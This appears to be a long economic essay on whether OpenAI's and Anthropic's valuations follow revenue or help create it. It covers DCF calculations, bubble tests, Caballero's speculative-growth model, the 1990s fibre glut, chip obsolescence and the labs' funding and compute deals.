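V = Σ Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + c) / ((r − c) × (1 + r)¹⁰)

V is the valuation, Rₜ is revenue in year t, and mₜ is the cash margin, meaning the fraction of revenue that becomes free cash flow. The discount rate is r, and c is the rate at which cash flow grows after year ten. The first term adds up years one to ten, and the second covers everything later. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate from its current level, that the margin rises in a straight line from −10%, and that c is 2%. The remaining unknown is R₁₀, the revenue in year ten. (Peterson's full formula also has two multipliers, for testing a lower valuation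 or a smaller second term. The main calculation sets both to 1.)

With a discount rate of 15% and a final margin of 25%, OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten. That would produce $330 billion of free cash flow, growing to $337 billion in year eleven. Dividing the year-eleven figure by 0.13, the discount rate minus the growth rate, gives $2.59 trillion as the value in year ten of all later cash flows. Discounted to today by dividing by 1.15¹⁰, or about 4.05, that is $640 billion. Cash flows from the first ten years contribute the other $212 billion.

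Three quarters of OpenAI's value comes from cash it would earn after year ten, and the fraction is almost the same for Anthropic. At a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, it rises to about 80% for both labs.

| Discount rate and final margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% and 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
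| 10% and 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% and 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

The required revenue is almost four times as high in the top row as in the bottom row. The bottom row's higher margin leaves 1.6 times as much cash from each dollar of revenue. Its lower discount rate makes the cash flows after year ten worth about 1.6 times as much in year ten, because the calculation divides by 0.08 instead of 0.13. The lower rate also makes that sum worth about 1.6 times as much today, because the calculation divides by 2.6 instead of 4.05. Together, the three effects mean that each dollar of year-ten revenue adds about four times as much to the present value of the cash flows after year ten, which make up most of the total value.

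Which row is more realistic depends partly on the margin. Peterson offers two established companies for comparison. ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying property and equipment, or 19.7% after also subtracting pay in shares. For Accenture, a consulting firm, the figures were 15.6% and 12.6%. Both companies were below 40%. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 was about 21% before subtracting pay in shares, but most of its compute contracts had not yet begun.

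To reach the revenue in the top row, OpenAI would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic by 41%. In the bottom row, the rates are 31% and 23%. Any of these would be extraordinary over a decade, though Anthropic grew by more than 41% in the third quarter alone. In the top row, the two labs together would need $2.79 trillion a year, which is 56% of a hypothetical $5 trillion market for AI software and services in 2036. In the bottom row, they would need 15% of it. Early losses raise the revenue required. If OpenAI ran the $278 billion deficit it has projected for 2026 to 2030, its requirement in the top row would rise to $1.63 trillion.

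Anthropic's valuation and revenue have both nearly doubled since Peterson's starting point. Rerunning the formula with its $1.75 trillion valuation and $81 billion run rate gives required growth of about 42% a year on the demanding assumptions and 24% on the generous ones, each only one percentage point higher than in May. Investors in November therefore needed about the same future growth as investors in May, which supports the view that the price followed revenue over that period.

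In another respect, the calculation gives the view less support. Doubling a lab's current revenue, with the same valuation and margins, lowers the revenue it needs in year ten by only 2% to 3%, so current revenue directly accounts for almost none of the price. It matters to investors as evidence of how fast the lab will grow, which they can read optimistically or pessimistically. Their mood can affect the discount rate as much as the growth rate they expect. If they became calmer about risk and lowered the discount rate from 15% to 10%, OpenAI's revenue path in the top row would be worth more than twice as much.

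### Statistical tests for a bubble

Economists also test the prices themselves for bubbles. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews two families of these tests. The SADF and GSADF tests check for explosive growth, in which a price rises faster the higher it already is, whereas in an ordinary market the level of a price does little to predict its next change. They examine many stretches of the data and keep the strongest result. LPPL models check for a more specific pattern, in which a price grows faster than exponentially while swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals.

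Both methods need a long series of frequent prices. A chipmaker such as Nvidia has one, but OpenAI has had only a handful of funding rounds, and Anthropic has been trading only since November.

An explosive price may also be correct. Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and a price that accurately followed it would have looked explosive too. To separate the two cases, an economist has to estimate what the company is worth, and the result is only as reliable as that estimate. A high price may mean either that investors are wrong or that the economist's model has left out something they know. Wang and Chen call this the joint-test problem. With estimates as wide as Peterson's, almost any recent price for OpenAI or Anthropic could be judged justified.

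Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They saw bubble-like features in highly valued private model developers, among others. They found more support for the prices of the largest listed infrastructure companies, which already had high revenue and margins. Their judgement of the labs predates Anthropic's accounts, which would probably have made it more favourable to Anthropic.

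Feedback can also make any test of this kind miss an unjustified price. Wang and Chen propose measuring "residual exuberance", the gap between a company's price and its estimated real value. If a high price helps a lab grow, the real value rises towards the price and the gap closes. A later test would then find no bubble, even if nothing had justified the original price.

### Revenue that earlier valuations helped to buy

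The same problem affects every comparison between price and revenue. Suppose investors always value a lab at 20 times its revenue. With revenue of $10 billion, the lab is valued at $200 billion, and it sells $20 billion of new shares to buy compute. Two years later its revenue is $30 billion and its valuation is $600 billion. If it would have reached $30 billion anyway, its valuation followed its revenue. If a lower valuation would have left it with less compute and only $20 billion of revenue, the earlier valuation produced a third of its later revenue and $200 billion of its later valuation. An analyst would see a ratio of 20 in both cases.

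Prices respond to revenue news, but this does not favor the view that valuations follow revenue over the feedback account. The last step of the feedback loop also requires investors to pay more when revenue rises. Evidence that valuations follow revenue therefore supports that step and leaves the others open.

Revenue probably depends on compute. According to Kitson, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lab that could not afford to keep training new ones would soon lose sales. Capacity may also limit how many customers a lab can serve. Peterson notes that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025 from about 1.9 gigawatts of compute. If revenue per gigawatt stayed the same, its planned data centres would bring in roughly $100 billion a year by the end of 2028. This assumes that customers would buy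 whatever OpenAI could supply. If they did, its revenue would depend directly on how much compute it could finance.

But a company can pay for compute without a high valuation, and Anthropic seems to have needed little of its investors' money. By mid-2026 it had used roughly $10 billion of that money, not much more than its operating loss in 2025. It could have raised that sum even at its March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, by selling about 14% of the company. In the first half of 2026, its customers' payments more than covered its cash costs. The much higher valuations of 2026 may have reassured suppliers or attracted staff, but Anthropic did not need to spend the cash it raised at those valuations to reach its mid-2026 revenue.

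OpenAI relied on investors much more than Anthropic did. Its operating loss in 2025 was about 60% of its costs. Some of those costs were not paid in cash, but OpenAI could hardly have spent as much without outside money. At the $300 billion valuation of March 2025, raising $21 billion meant selling about 7% of the company. At a quarter of that valuation, it would have meant selling 22%, and OpenAI might well have chosen to build less. OpenAI's current revenue is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's that valuations follow demand, even though investors pay a similar multiple for both.

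## The view that an optimistic price can build what it priced

Even if investors overpaid for OpenAI in 2025, their money bought computing power that OpenAI's present revenue partly depends on. A price that is too high can therefore have a lasting effect, even if it later collapses.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds this idea into a model of the whole economy. The paper opens with John Maynard Keynes's view that some of the investment in the boom of the late 1920s was ill-judged, but that the construction it paid for had made the world much richer. In Caballero's model, investors overrate AI and fund a burst of construction, and the price then falls. If it falls late enough, the economy keeps what it built. In this model, a crash in AI valuations would therefore not necessarily reverse the development they had funded.

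### From prices to construction

The model links prices to construction through Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a data centre costs $1 billion to build and investors value it at $1.2 billion, q is 1.2. Caballero assumes that

growth of capital = ψ log q − δ

where ψ measures how strongly construction responds to the price, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. The paper's numerical example sets ψ to 0.4 and δ to 5%. Capital then holds steady when q is 1.133, because 0.4 times the natural logarithm of 1.133 is 0.05. If the price is 5% higher than that, capital grows by about 2% a year.

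Capital here includes ordinary machines and buildings as well as AI systems, which do work that people would otherwise do. While capital is scarce, firms buy only ordinary machines, and each extra machine earns less than the last because the number of workers is limited. Once capital is plentiful enough, firms also buy AI. They can then add AI systems to work with the extra machines, so the return on extra capital stops falling. It starts falling again when AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of data or electricity.

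AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Caballero assumes that owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer, so they become willing to hold capital at a lower return. When the economy is at rest, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience (7% in the example) and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth (set to 1). Owners of a larger capital stock are richer, so they accept a lower interest rate.

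### Two states and a threshold

The economy can stay at any level of capital where capital earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that owners require. Caballero's example has three such levels. There would normally be only one if owners did not save more as they got richer. The capital figures below come from the paper, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

| | Capital | Yearly earnings per unit of capital | Interest rate | Wage (low state = 100) | Workers' share of income |
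|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low state | 1.15 | 0.091 | 3.0% | 100 | 67% |
| Threshold | 1.28 | 0.089 | 2.9% | 101.2 | 65% |
| High state | 1.53 | 0.086 | 2.6% | 103.5 | 62% |

The high state has a third more capital than the low state. Each unit of capital earns less, but the owners accept the lower return because they are richer. The middle level is unstable and separates the economies that can reach the high state from those that fall back to the low one. So the feedback's loop gain varies with the level of capital, and the feedback sustains itself only above the middle level.

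In all three rows q is 1.133, the price at which capital neither grows nor shrinks. Investors therefore pay unusually high prices for capital only during the transition to the high state, not in the high state itself.

### Why correct prices leave the economy in the low state

Capital takes years to build, but its price can change overnight. One might therefore expect investors who knew about the high state to raise the price at once, which would fund the construction.

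In the model, investors won't do this if they price capital correctly. Between 1.15 and 1.28, capital earns less than its owners require. Investors would pay more than the break-even price only if they expected the price to keep rising. But a price that kept rising would lead to more and more construction, until the owners had nothing left to consume. Investors can work this out in advance, so they settle on the low price.

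This conclusion depends on how Caballero built the model, including assumptions about the paths prices can follow, which the paper checks only for its numerical example. In a June 2026 draft, Caballero notes that an earlier model of speculative growth, written with two co-authors, did allow correct expectations to move an economy from the low state to the high one.

### How a mistaken belief can move the economy

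Now suppose investors wrongly believe that capital earns an extra return of x each year. They pay more for it, and firms build more. The extra return never arrives, so investors gradually lower their estimate:

x after t years = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

Here x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is the speed at which investors learn. The high state can be reached from the low one only if x is at least 0.29 percentage points. Caballero compares two cases that both start at 5 points but differ in how fast investors learn.

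| Years since the start | Believed extra return, slow learning (h₀ = 0.05) | Believed extra return, fast learning (h₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 0.83 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 0.45 points |
| 16 | 2.8 points | 0.29 points |

With slow learning, investors are still optimistic when capital passes the threshold of 1.28. From then on, capital no longer depends on their mistake, so it still ends up at 1.53 even though the price falls as their optimism fades.

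With fast learning, capital never reaches the threshold. The belief stays above the minimum for 16 years, but for most of that time it is so weak that the price barely exceeds break-even and capital hardly grows. When the belief falls below the minimum, the price drops suddenly and capital shrinks back to 1.15.

There is a limit to how much a stronger belief could speed this up, because owners pay for construction by consuming less. In the example, they would have nothing left to consume if capital grew by more than about 2.5% a year, so reaching the threshold takes at least four years.

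Caballero's model implies that an analyst who exposes an overvaluation early may do harm by stopping the construction just before it could sustain itself. In the model, workers gain if the transition succeeds and are no worse off if it fails, while owners bear the losses. But the model assumes full employment and workers who own no shares, so it leaves out the lost jobs and shrunken pensions that often follow a crash. Interest rates also rise during the boom before falling in the high state, which makes it harder to infer AI forecasts from bond yields.

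Caballero's example proves that an overvaluation can have a permanent effect under these assumptions. Caballero did not fit the example to real data, and it gives no estimate of how likely such an effect is or how close today's economy might be to such a threshold.

### Booms and busts without a mistake

Share prices could also rise and fall without investors making any mistake. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, model investors who don't know how productive a new technology will be. A few firms try it on a small scale, and investors learn from the results. Good results raise those firms' share prices, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, in which case a later disappointment would hurt everyone at once. Investors can't avoid that risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, which pushes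 prices down. Close to adoption, this effect can outweigh the good news.

In the paper's simulations, only about 2% of new technologies reached wide adoption. For those that did, the new firms' market value relative to their book value typically rose and then fell for about five years. This rise and fall looks like a bubble in hindsight, partly because historians study the few technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found similar patterns in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000.

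Caballero borrows from Pástor and Veronesi the idea that investors learn about a technology over time. In his model, the price also funds the capital, whereas in theirs it has no effect on how good the technology turns out to be.

Their explanation of bubbles now looks weak. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code. With the original settings, share prices rose and fell only in a simplified version, where the economy makes a single decision about adoption on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. When firms can adopt at any time, the risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising. The theory also requires profitability to improve while prices fall, but Gutierrez and Ready found that both fell in the dot-com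 crash. For AI shares, both rose up to December 2025, the end of their data.

### The false forecast behind the fibre boom

In the late 1990s, investors financed a great deal of fibre-optic cable because they mistakenly believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or every three months in some versions of the claim. That mistake makes the fibre boom a useful test of Caballero's idea.

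Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed that traffic could not have kept doubling every three months, which would mean growing 16-fold each year. The American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would have given each of the world's 500 million users about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, when most of them had modems that could manage at most 28,000. Traffic did grow at roughly the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, but in other years it only about doubled.

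The claim came from UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, reports that UUNet routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, blames its executives less, writing that they had mostly talked about UUNet's own capacity and that others mistook this for the traffic of the whole internet. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in a 1998 report. TaoSecurity, in *Words Matter* (2003), found that the report's source for it was a telephone interview.

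Investors were slow to learn of the slower growth. Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, published evidence of it in October 1998, but a UUNet executive was still repeating the old figure in September 2000. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. Dreazen reports that the price of capacity then fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of its earlier level. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports more than 60 bankruptcies in the industry. TaoSecurity quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

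In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Dreazen puts the figure at 2.7% a year later. These figures probably exaggerate the waste, because a company that has paid to dig a trench has good reason to lay spare fibre in it. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) found that many companies were swapping and leasing routes on each other's networks. After removing these shared routes, it concluded that companies had not built too many routes. But the study measured the length of the routes, so companies may still have laid far too much fibre along each one.

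Some investors expected new network capacity to create its own demand, much as a self-reinforcing valuation would require. Odlyzko's data on a link between SWITCH, the Swiss research network, and the United States suggest otherwise. SWITCH tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, when it was badly congested, but traffic growth picked up only briefly. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic grew by a steady 88% a year, even though capacity grew by 165% a year. These data cover only a single academic link.

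### What happened to the cable

Accounts differ on what happened to the unused fibre. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* claims that the industry eventually used all of it. About a decade after the crash, Communications of the ACM described much of the capacity as still unused, though nobody knew how much.

In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) reports an impression among people in the industry that much of the fibre laid around 2000 never carried traffic, because better fibre came on the market. But companies had often buried four ducts and filled only one, and at least some later ran the better fibre through the empty ones. In a reply, the network engineer Magorian pointed out that most long-distance fibre of that period was a standard type that should still work. Odlyzko asked for hard data from even one large carrier.

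The fibre boom therefore supports Caballero's general point, since mistaken investors paid for ducts and cable that others could later use cheaply. It supports the model less well, because in a successful transition capital keeps growing after the price corrects, whereas companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade. The boom seems mainly to have brought forward construction that would have happened later anyway.

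### How long AI chips stay useful

The main objection to applying this view to AI is that chips don't last as long as cable. With 2.7% of the fibre in use and traffic doubling every year, demand would have taken just over five years to catch up with capacity. Cable is still usable after that long, but many AI chips might be worn out or obsolete.

A chip can become obsolete while it still works. Suppose one rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to power and house. If better chips push the rent down by 30% a year, the rent drops below 50 cents after about four years, and the owner should switch the chip off. If the rent falls by 15% a year, the chip is worth running for about eight and a half years. A chip's useful life therefore depends on how fast new chips improve and how scarce computing power is, as well as on wear.

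Caballero's example is very sensitive to how fast capital loses value. With the other numbers unchanged, the high state disappears if capital loses more than about 5.2% of its value a year, barely above the 5% that the paper assumes. Above about 7.4%, no amount of AI capacity would bring it back. AI makes up only about 11% of all capital in the high state, which limits the effect of its short life. But if AI capital lost 20% a year and everything else lost 5%, the average would still be about 6.6%, which is above the 5.2% limit. This is a rough calculation on made-up numbers, and the high state could survive faster wear if AI were more productive. The objection is still serious, because quick obsolescence could remove the high state.

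Fibre also went out of date faster than it wore out. Companies sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, but Odlyzko thought the capacity would be useful for only about three years, because a customer whose traffic doubled every year would by then need a link almost ten times as large. The ducts stayed useful for longer. Buildings and electricity connections could do the same for AI, since a company can put new chips in an old data centre. Trained models go out of date much sooner, judging by Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old.

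AI companies also seem to be using what they build. Anthropic's heavy spending on short-term compute suggests a shortage, while most of the fibre carried no traffic when it was new. If a chip earns back its cost in three years, it doesn't need to last ten. But a crash could also cut demand from start-ups that depend on investors, and chips bought just before the crash would then lose much of their value before demand recovered.

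### Why the model cannot pick a winner

Caballero's model has a single stock of capital, and all its investors share one belief. It contains no rival labs, so it can't be used to predict whether OpenAI or Anthropic would survive a crash. The economy could reach the high state while a lab's shareholders lost everything and another company bought its data centres cheaply. Something like this happened with fibre. Dreazen reports that the network company Level 3 lost more than 95% of its stock market value, then raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals.

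Even a company with an accurate forecast can fail if its rivals are too optimistic. Global Crossing, which laid cable under the Atlantic, based its business plan on traffic doubling every year, which was about right. According to Odlyzko, it expected competitors to struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. They got them, encouraged by the belief that traffic was growing much faster, and Global Crossing went bankrupt along with many of these competitors.

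## Do higher valuations bring labs more capital and compute?

The feedback loop can start only if a higher valuation brings a lab more money and the lab uses it to buy compute it would otherwise have lacked. Economists have long studied whether a rise in the share price leads an ordinary company to invest more. Share prices and investment tend to rise together, but good prospects would raise both even if managers ignored the share price, so researchers have to separate the effect of the price from the effect of the prospects.

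### Share prices and investment in ordinary companies

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, studied American companies from 1960 to 1987, using 7,950 three-year periods. For each period, they compared the growth of a company's capital spending with its abnormal return, the part of its share return that movements in the whole market don't explain. They then held the growth of its sales and cash flow constant to test, in effect, whether managers who already knew how their business would do still responded to the share price.

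Morck and his colleagues found that sales and cash flow explained 20.8% of the variation in investment growth, and that adding share returns raised this to 24.6%. They concluded that the stock market "may not be a complete sideshow", but was not central either.

An abnormal return of 30% over three years went with about 10% more investment growth, which is a substantial response. Prices still added little to the explained variation because investment growth varied so much for other reasons. In a quarter of the three-year periods, investment grew by more than 77%.

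Holding sales constant could also hide part of the effect. If a high share price leads to investment and the investment leads to sales, the method attributes those sales to the company's prospects. Morck and colleagues thought this mattered little, because a doubling of sales was associated with extra investment that added only about 5.6% a year to a company's capital, which could hardly have doubled its sales. This argument is weaker for an AI lab, whose sales may depend directly on how much compute it can buy.

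Another of their results is more direct evidence against the loop. Knowing whether a company had sold many new shares raised the explained variation by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for knowing whether it had borrowed heavily. Most of these companies evidently did not fund their expansion by selling expensive shares.

Blanchard, Rhee and Summers (1990), in *The Stock Market, Profit and Investment*, looked at the whole American economy from 1900 to 1988. They split Tobin's q into two parts:

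q = V/K = (F/K) × (V/F)

K is the replacement cost of companies' capital, V is its market value, and F is the value of the profits it should produce. F/K measures fundamentals, and V/F measures how highly the market values companies relative to those fundamentals. Nobody can observe F, so one version of the analysis used dividends as a stand-in. A 10% rise in F/K went with about 5.9% more investment, and a 10% rise in V/F with about 3.0% more. The difference was not statistically significant.

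Even the 3.0% may be too high. Dividends miss some good news about profits, and the method then counts that news as generosity. If a fraction x of the measured changes in generosity is really news about profits, then

measured effect of generosity = x × (effect of fundamentals) + (1 − x) × (true effect of generosity)

If x is one half, the true effect of generosity would be close to zero, because the measured 0.30 is almost exactly half of 0.59. Blanchard and colleagues preferred this kind of interpretation, but acknowledged that readers who started with different beliefs could reasonably keep them. They also pointed out that investment did not fall much after the 1987 crash, although it should have if companies based their investment on share prices.

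Barro (1989), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, gave share prices more weight, finding that changes in American prices predicted investment well even after accounting for profits. But American prices also predicted Canadian investment better than Canadian prices did, which he could not explain. This result is easier to explain if share prices mostly reflected news about the economy than if they mattered mainly by making it cheaper for a company to raise money by selling its own shares.

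### Companies that have to sell shares

These averages include many companies that could pay for their plans out of profits. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, argued that share prices should matter mainly to companies that can't. In their model, a company depends on selling shares if

W < K × (1 − D)

Here K is the amount a company would ideally invest, D is the fraction of that it can borrow, and W is the money it already has, including any unused capacity to borrow. Suppose a lab wants to spend $100 billion and can borrow 40% of it. If it has $60 billion of its own, it can cover the rest without selling shares, so it can ignore its share price. If it has only $20 billion, it needs to sell $40 billion of shares, and it may build less if investors undervalue them.

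To test this, Baker and his colleagues used 52,101 yearly observations of American companies from 1980 to 1999. They ranked companies by an index that counts debt as a sign of dependence and counts cash, cash flow and dividends as signs of independence. In the least dependent fifth, an extra dollar of market value went with 1.2 cents more capital spending in the following year. In the most dependent fifth, it went with 3.3 cents. (The study reports these as coefficients of 0.012 and 0.033 on q.)

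The most dependent companies might have had share prices that reflected more information about their prospects. To check this, the researchers looked at share returns over the next three years, because overpriced shares should do badly later. Higher investment was more strongly associated with poor later returns among dependent companies than among others. This suggests that some of their extra investment came from overpricing, though later returns are a noisy measure of overpricing.

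Even at 3.3 cents, each dollar of spending would have to create about $24 of value beyond its cost to produce a strong loop, with a gain of 0.8. The 3.3 cents covers only one year and leaves out research spending, so the full response to a lasting rise in price would be larger. Five years at the same rate would bring the total to about 16 cents.

OpenAI in 2025 closely resembled the dependent companies. It was young and losing money, and its plans required more cash than it had. Anthropic resembled them too until recently, but by mid-2026 it had plenty of cash and its operations were bringing in more. On this measure, a moderate fall in Anthropic's share price should have had little immediate effect on what it built.

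The model also implies that once a company's share price is high enough, further increases can stop affecting how much it invests. An overvalued company sells as many shares as it can, but it has no reason to spend the proceeds on projects that aren't worth their cost, so it keeps the rest as cash. Anthropic's unspent billions fit this description. But Baker and colleagues note that investors may expect a company to do something concrete with their money, in which case a very high price could still lead to more building.

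### What the labs did with higher valuations

A higher valuation gives a lab more to spend only if the lab raises more money, instead of selling a smaller stake for the same sum. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), so the investors bought 6.7% of the company. At February's valuation of $380 billion, $65 billion would have bought 17.1%, and selling 6.7% would have raised only about $26 billion.

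The fractions that the labs actually sold changed surprisingly little.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Fraction sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion, partly conditional | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
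| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

Both labs used their higher valuations mostly to raise more money rather than to sell smaller stakes. Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose by $585 billion and its round size rose by $35 billion, so it raised 6 cents more for each extra dollar of valuation. OpenAI raised about 15 cents more per extra dollar between its two rounds.

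The loop would produce this pattern, but faster growth could too. A lab with three times as many customers needs more chips whatever its valuation. The labs might have raised similar sums at lower valuations by selling larger stakes, although their owners would probably have objected at some point.

OpenAI's attempt to raise money in the autumn of 2026 is useful evidence on how valuation affects capital because the price fell. When demand was weak, OpenAI cut both its valuation and the amount it sought. It did not sell a larger stake to make up for the lower price. However, doubts about OpenAI's business may have limited how much investors would offer at any price.

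### AMD's shares as a discount on its chips

A lab can also benefit from another company's high valuation. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of chips made by AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares later, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each (AMD, 2025).

OpenAI receives the shares in stages. The first batch depends on the first gigawatt of chips, and later batches depend on purchases rising towards 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

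Buying all 160 million AMD shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. At $164.67, AMD's last closing price before the announcement, the shares were worth $26.3 billion, but OpenAI couldn't collect that full amount at that price because some of the shares stay locked until the price reaches $600. At $600, all the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt.

The warrant works like a discount that grows with AMD's share price. If investors react to OpenAI's orders by bidding up AMD, OpenAI can sell its AMD shares and put the money towards the chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, since they then own a smaller part of the company. They gain only if the deal raises AMD's value by roughly a tenth.

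The conditions AMD announced do not include OpenAI's valuation. The valuation could still have helped indirectly, by persuading AMD that OpenAI could pay for 6 gigawatts. The discount comes from optimism about AMD. AMD planned to start deployment in the second half of 2026, so the warrant could not have paid for much of OpenAI's earlier growth.

### Announcements and signed contracts

AMD described its deal as a definitive agreement, but some equally famous deals were much less firm. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A letter of intent sets out a plan that usually neither side has to carry out. Nvidia later agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 round, so counting the announcement as capital would have overstated its contribution by $70 billion.

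Anthropic's prospectus shows more clearly what such deals require. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) traces payments to and from Anthropic. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and have promised it more money on certain conditions. They also sell it compute under contracts with minimum payments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimums below, which come from the November amendment.

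| Supplier | Invested under its 2026 agreement | Further money available | What unlocks it | Anthropic's minimum payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | up to $20 billion | revenue targets and terms in compute contracts | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | up to $15 billion | new compute capacity, in steps of $5 billion | $110.0 billion |

Critics of circular deals suspect that suppliers are buying their own products through the labs. The table shows that this could account for only part of Anthropic's purchases from Google and Amazon. Even if both companies paid out everything in these agreements, the money would cover about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and less than a fifth of those to Amazon. Anthropic would have to get the rest elsewhere, mainly from customers.

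The conditions on these investments also support the view that revenue brings in capital. Google can defer its money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Amazon's depends on Anthropic taking more capacity. Neither has tied its money to a particular Anthropic valuation. A higher valuation does let them invest more before they reach the ownership limits in their agreements, which are 14.99% of Anthropic for Google and 12% for Amazon, unless they waive them. If Amazon received shares at about the market price, $15 billion would buy almost 4% of Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion, but only 1% at $1.5 trillion.

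Anthropic's deal with the chipmaker Broadcom is closer to an ordinary loan, and an expensive one. Anthropic can pay rent on Broadcom's equipment with up to $42 billion of IOUs instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The IOUs carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years. Anthropic agreed to this in March 2026, weeks after investors had valued it at $380 billion, so its high valuation evidently did not make all of its capital cheap. The loan did let it obtain chips without selling shares or spending its cash.

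Other commitments are less firm than they sound. The SpaceX contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel them after early 2027. A further $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips is an estimate that depends on delivery and price. Newspaper totals for Anthropic's commitments therefore varied widely. On the day of the first filing, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted cloud contracts and the Google chips, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also counted chip leases and reached as much as $750 billion.

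### How a rising valuation caused an $80 billion loss

A higher valuation also changed the accounts of Anthropic and its investors, without moving any cash. Some of Amazon's early investment took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion and can convert the loan into 100 million shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $50 each, the value of the note rises from about $1 billion to $5 billion. The investor can then report a $4 billion gain, and the lab has to report a $4 billion loss because the note it owes is worth more.

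Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) attributed much of it to the rising value of its convertible notes. According to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026), the notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice, so the net loss is almost no indication of whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

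Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and that its stake was worth $74.2 billion at the February valuation. By May, the price per share had risen about 137%, which would have taken the stake to roughly $175 billion. Cape Fear Advisors note that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic preferred stock.

Amazon can't spend a paper gain on data centres unless it sells shares or borrows against them. The gain may have made its managers and shareholders more willing to invest again, and Amazon committed more money in April 2026. But Amazon also won a very large customer, which would have been a good reason to invest even if the stake had not risen in value.

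### From money to compute to better models

More capital doesn't always get a lab more compute, at least not quickly. Anthropic's suppliers build AI products of their own, and Forlini quotes the prospectus's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". When chips are scarce, higher valuations across the industry may mostly raise chip prices, though a single lab can still outbid its rivals. Anthropic got extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue per dollar of compute fell.

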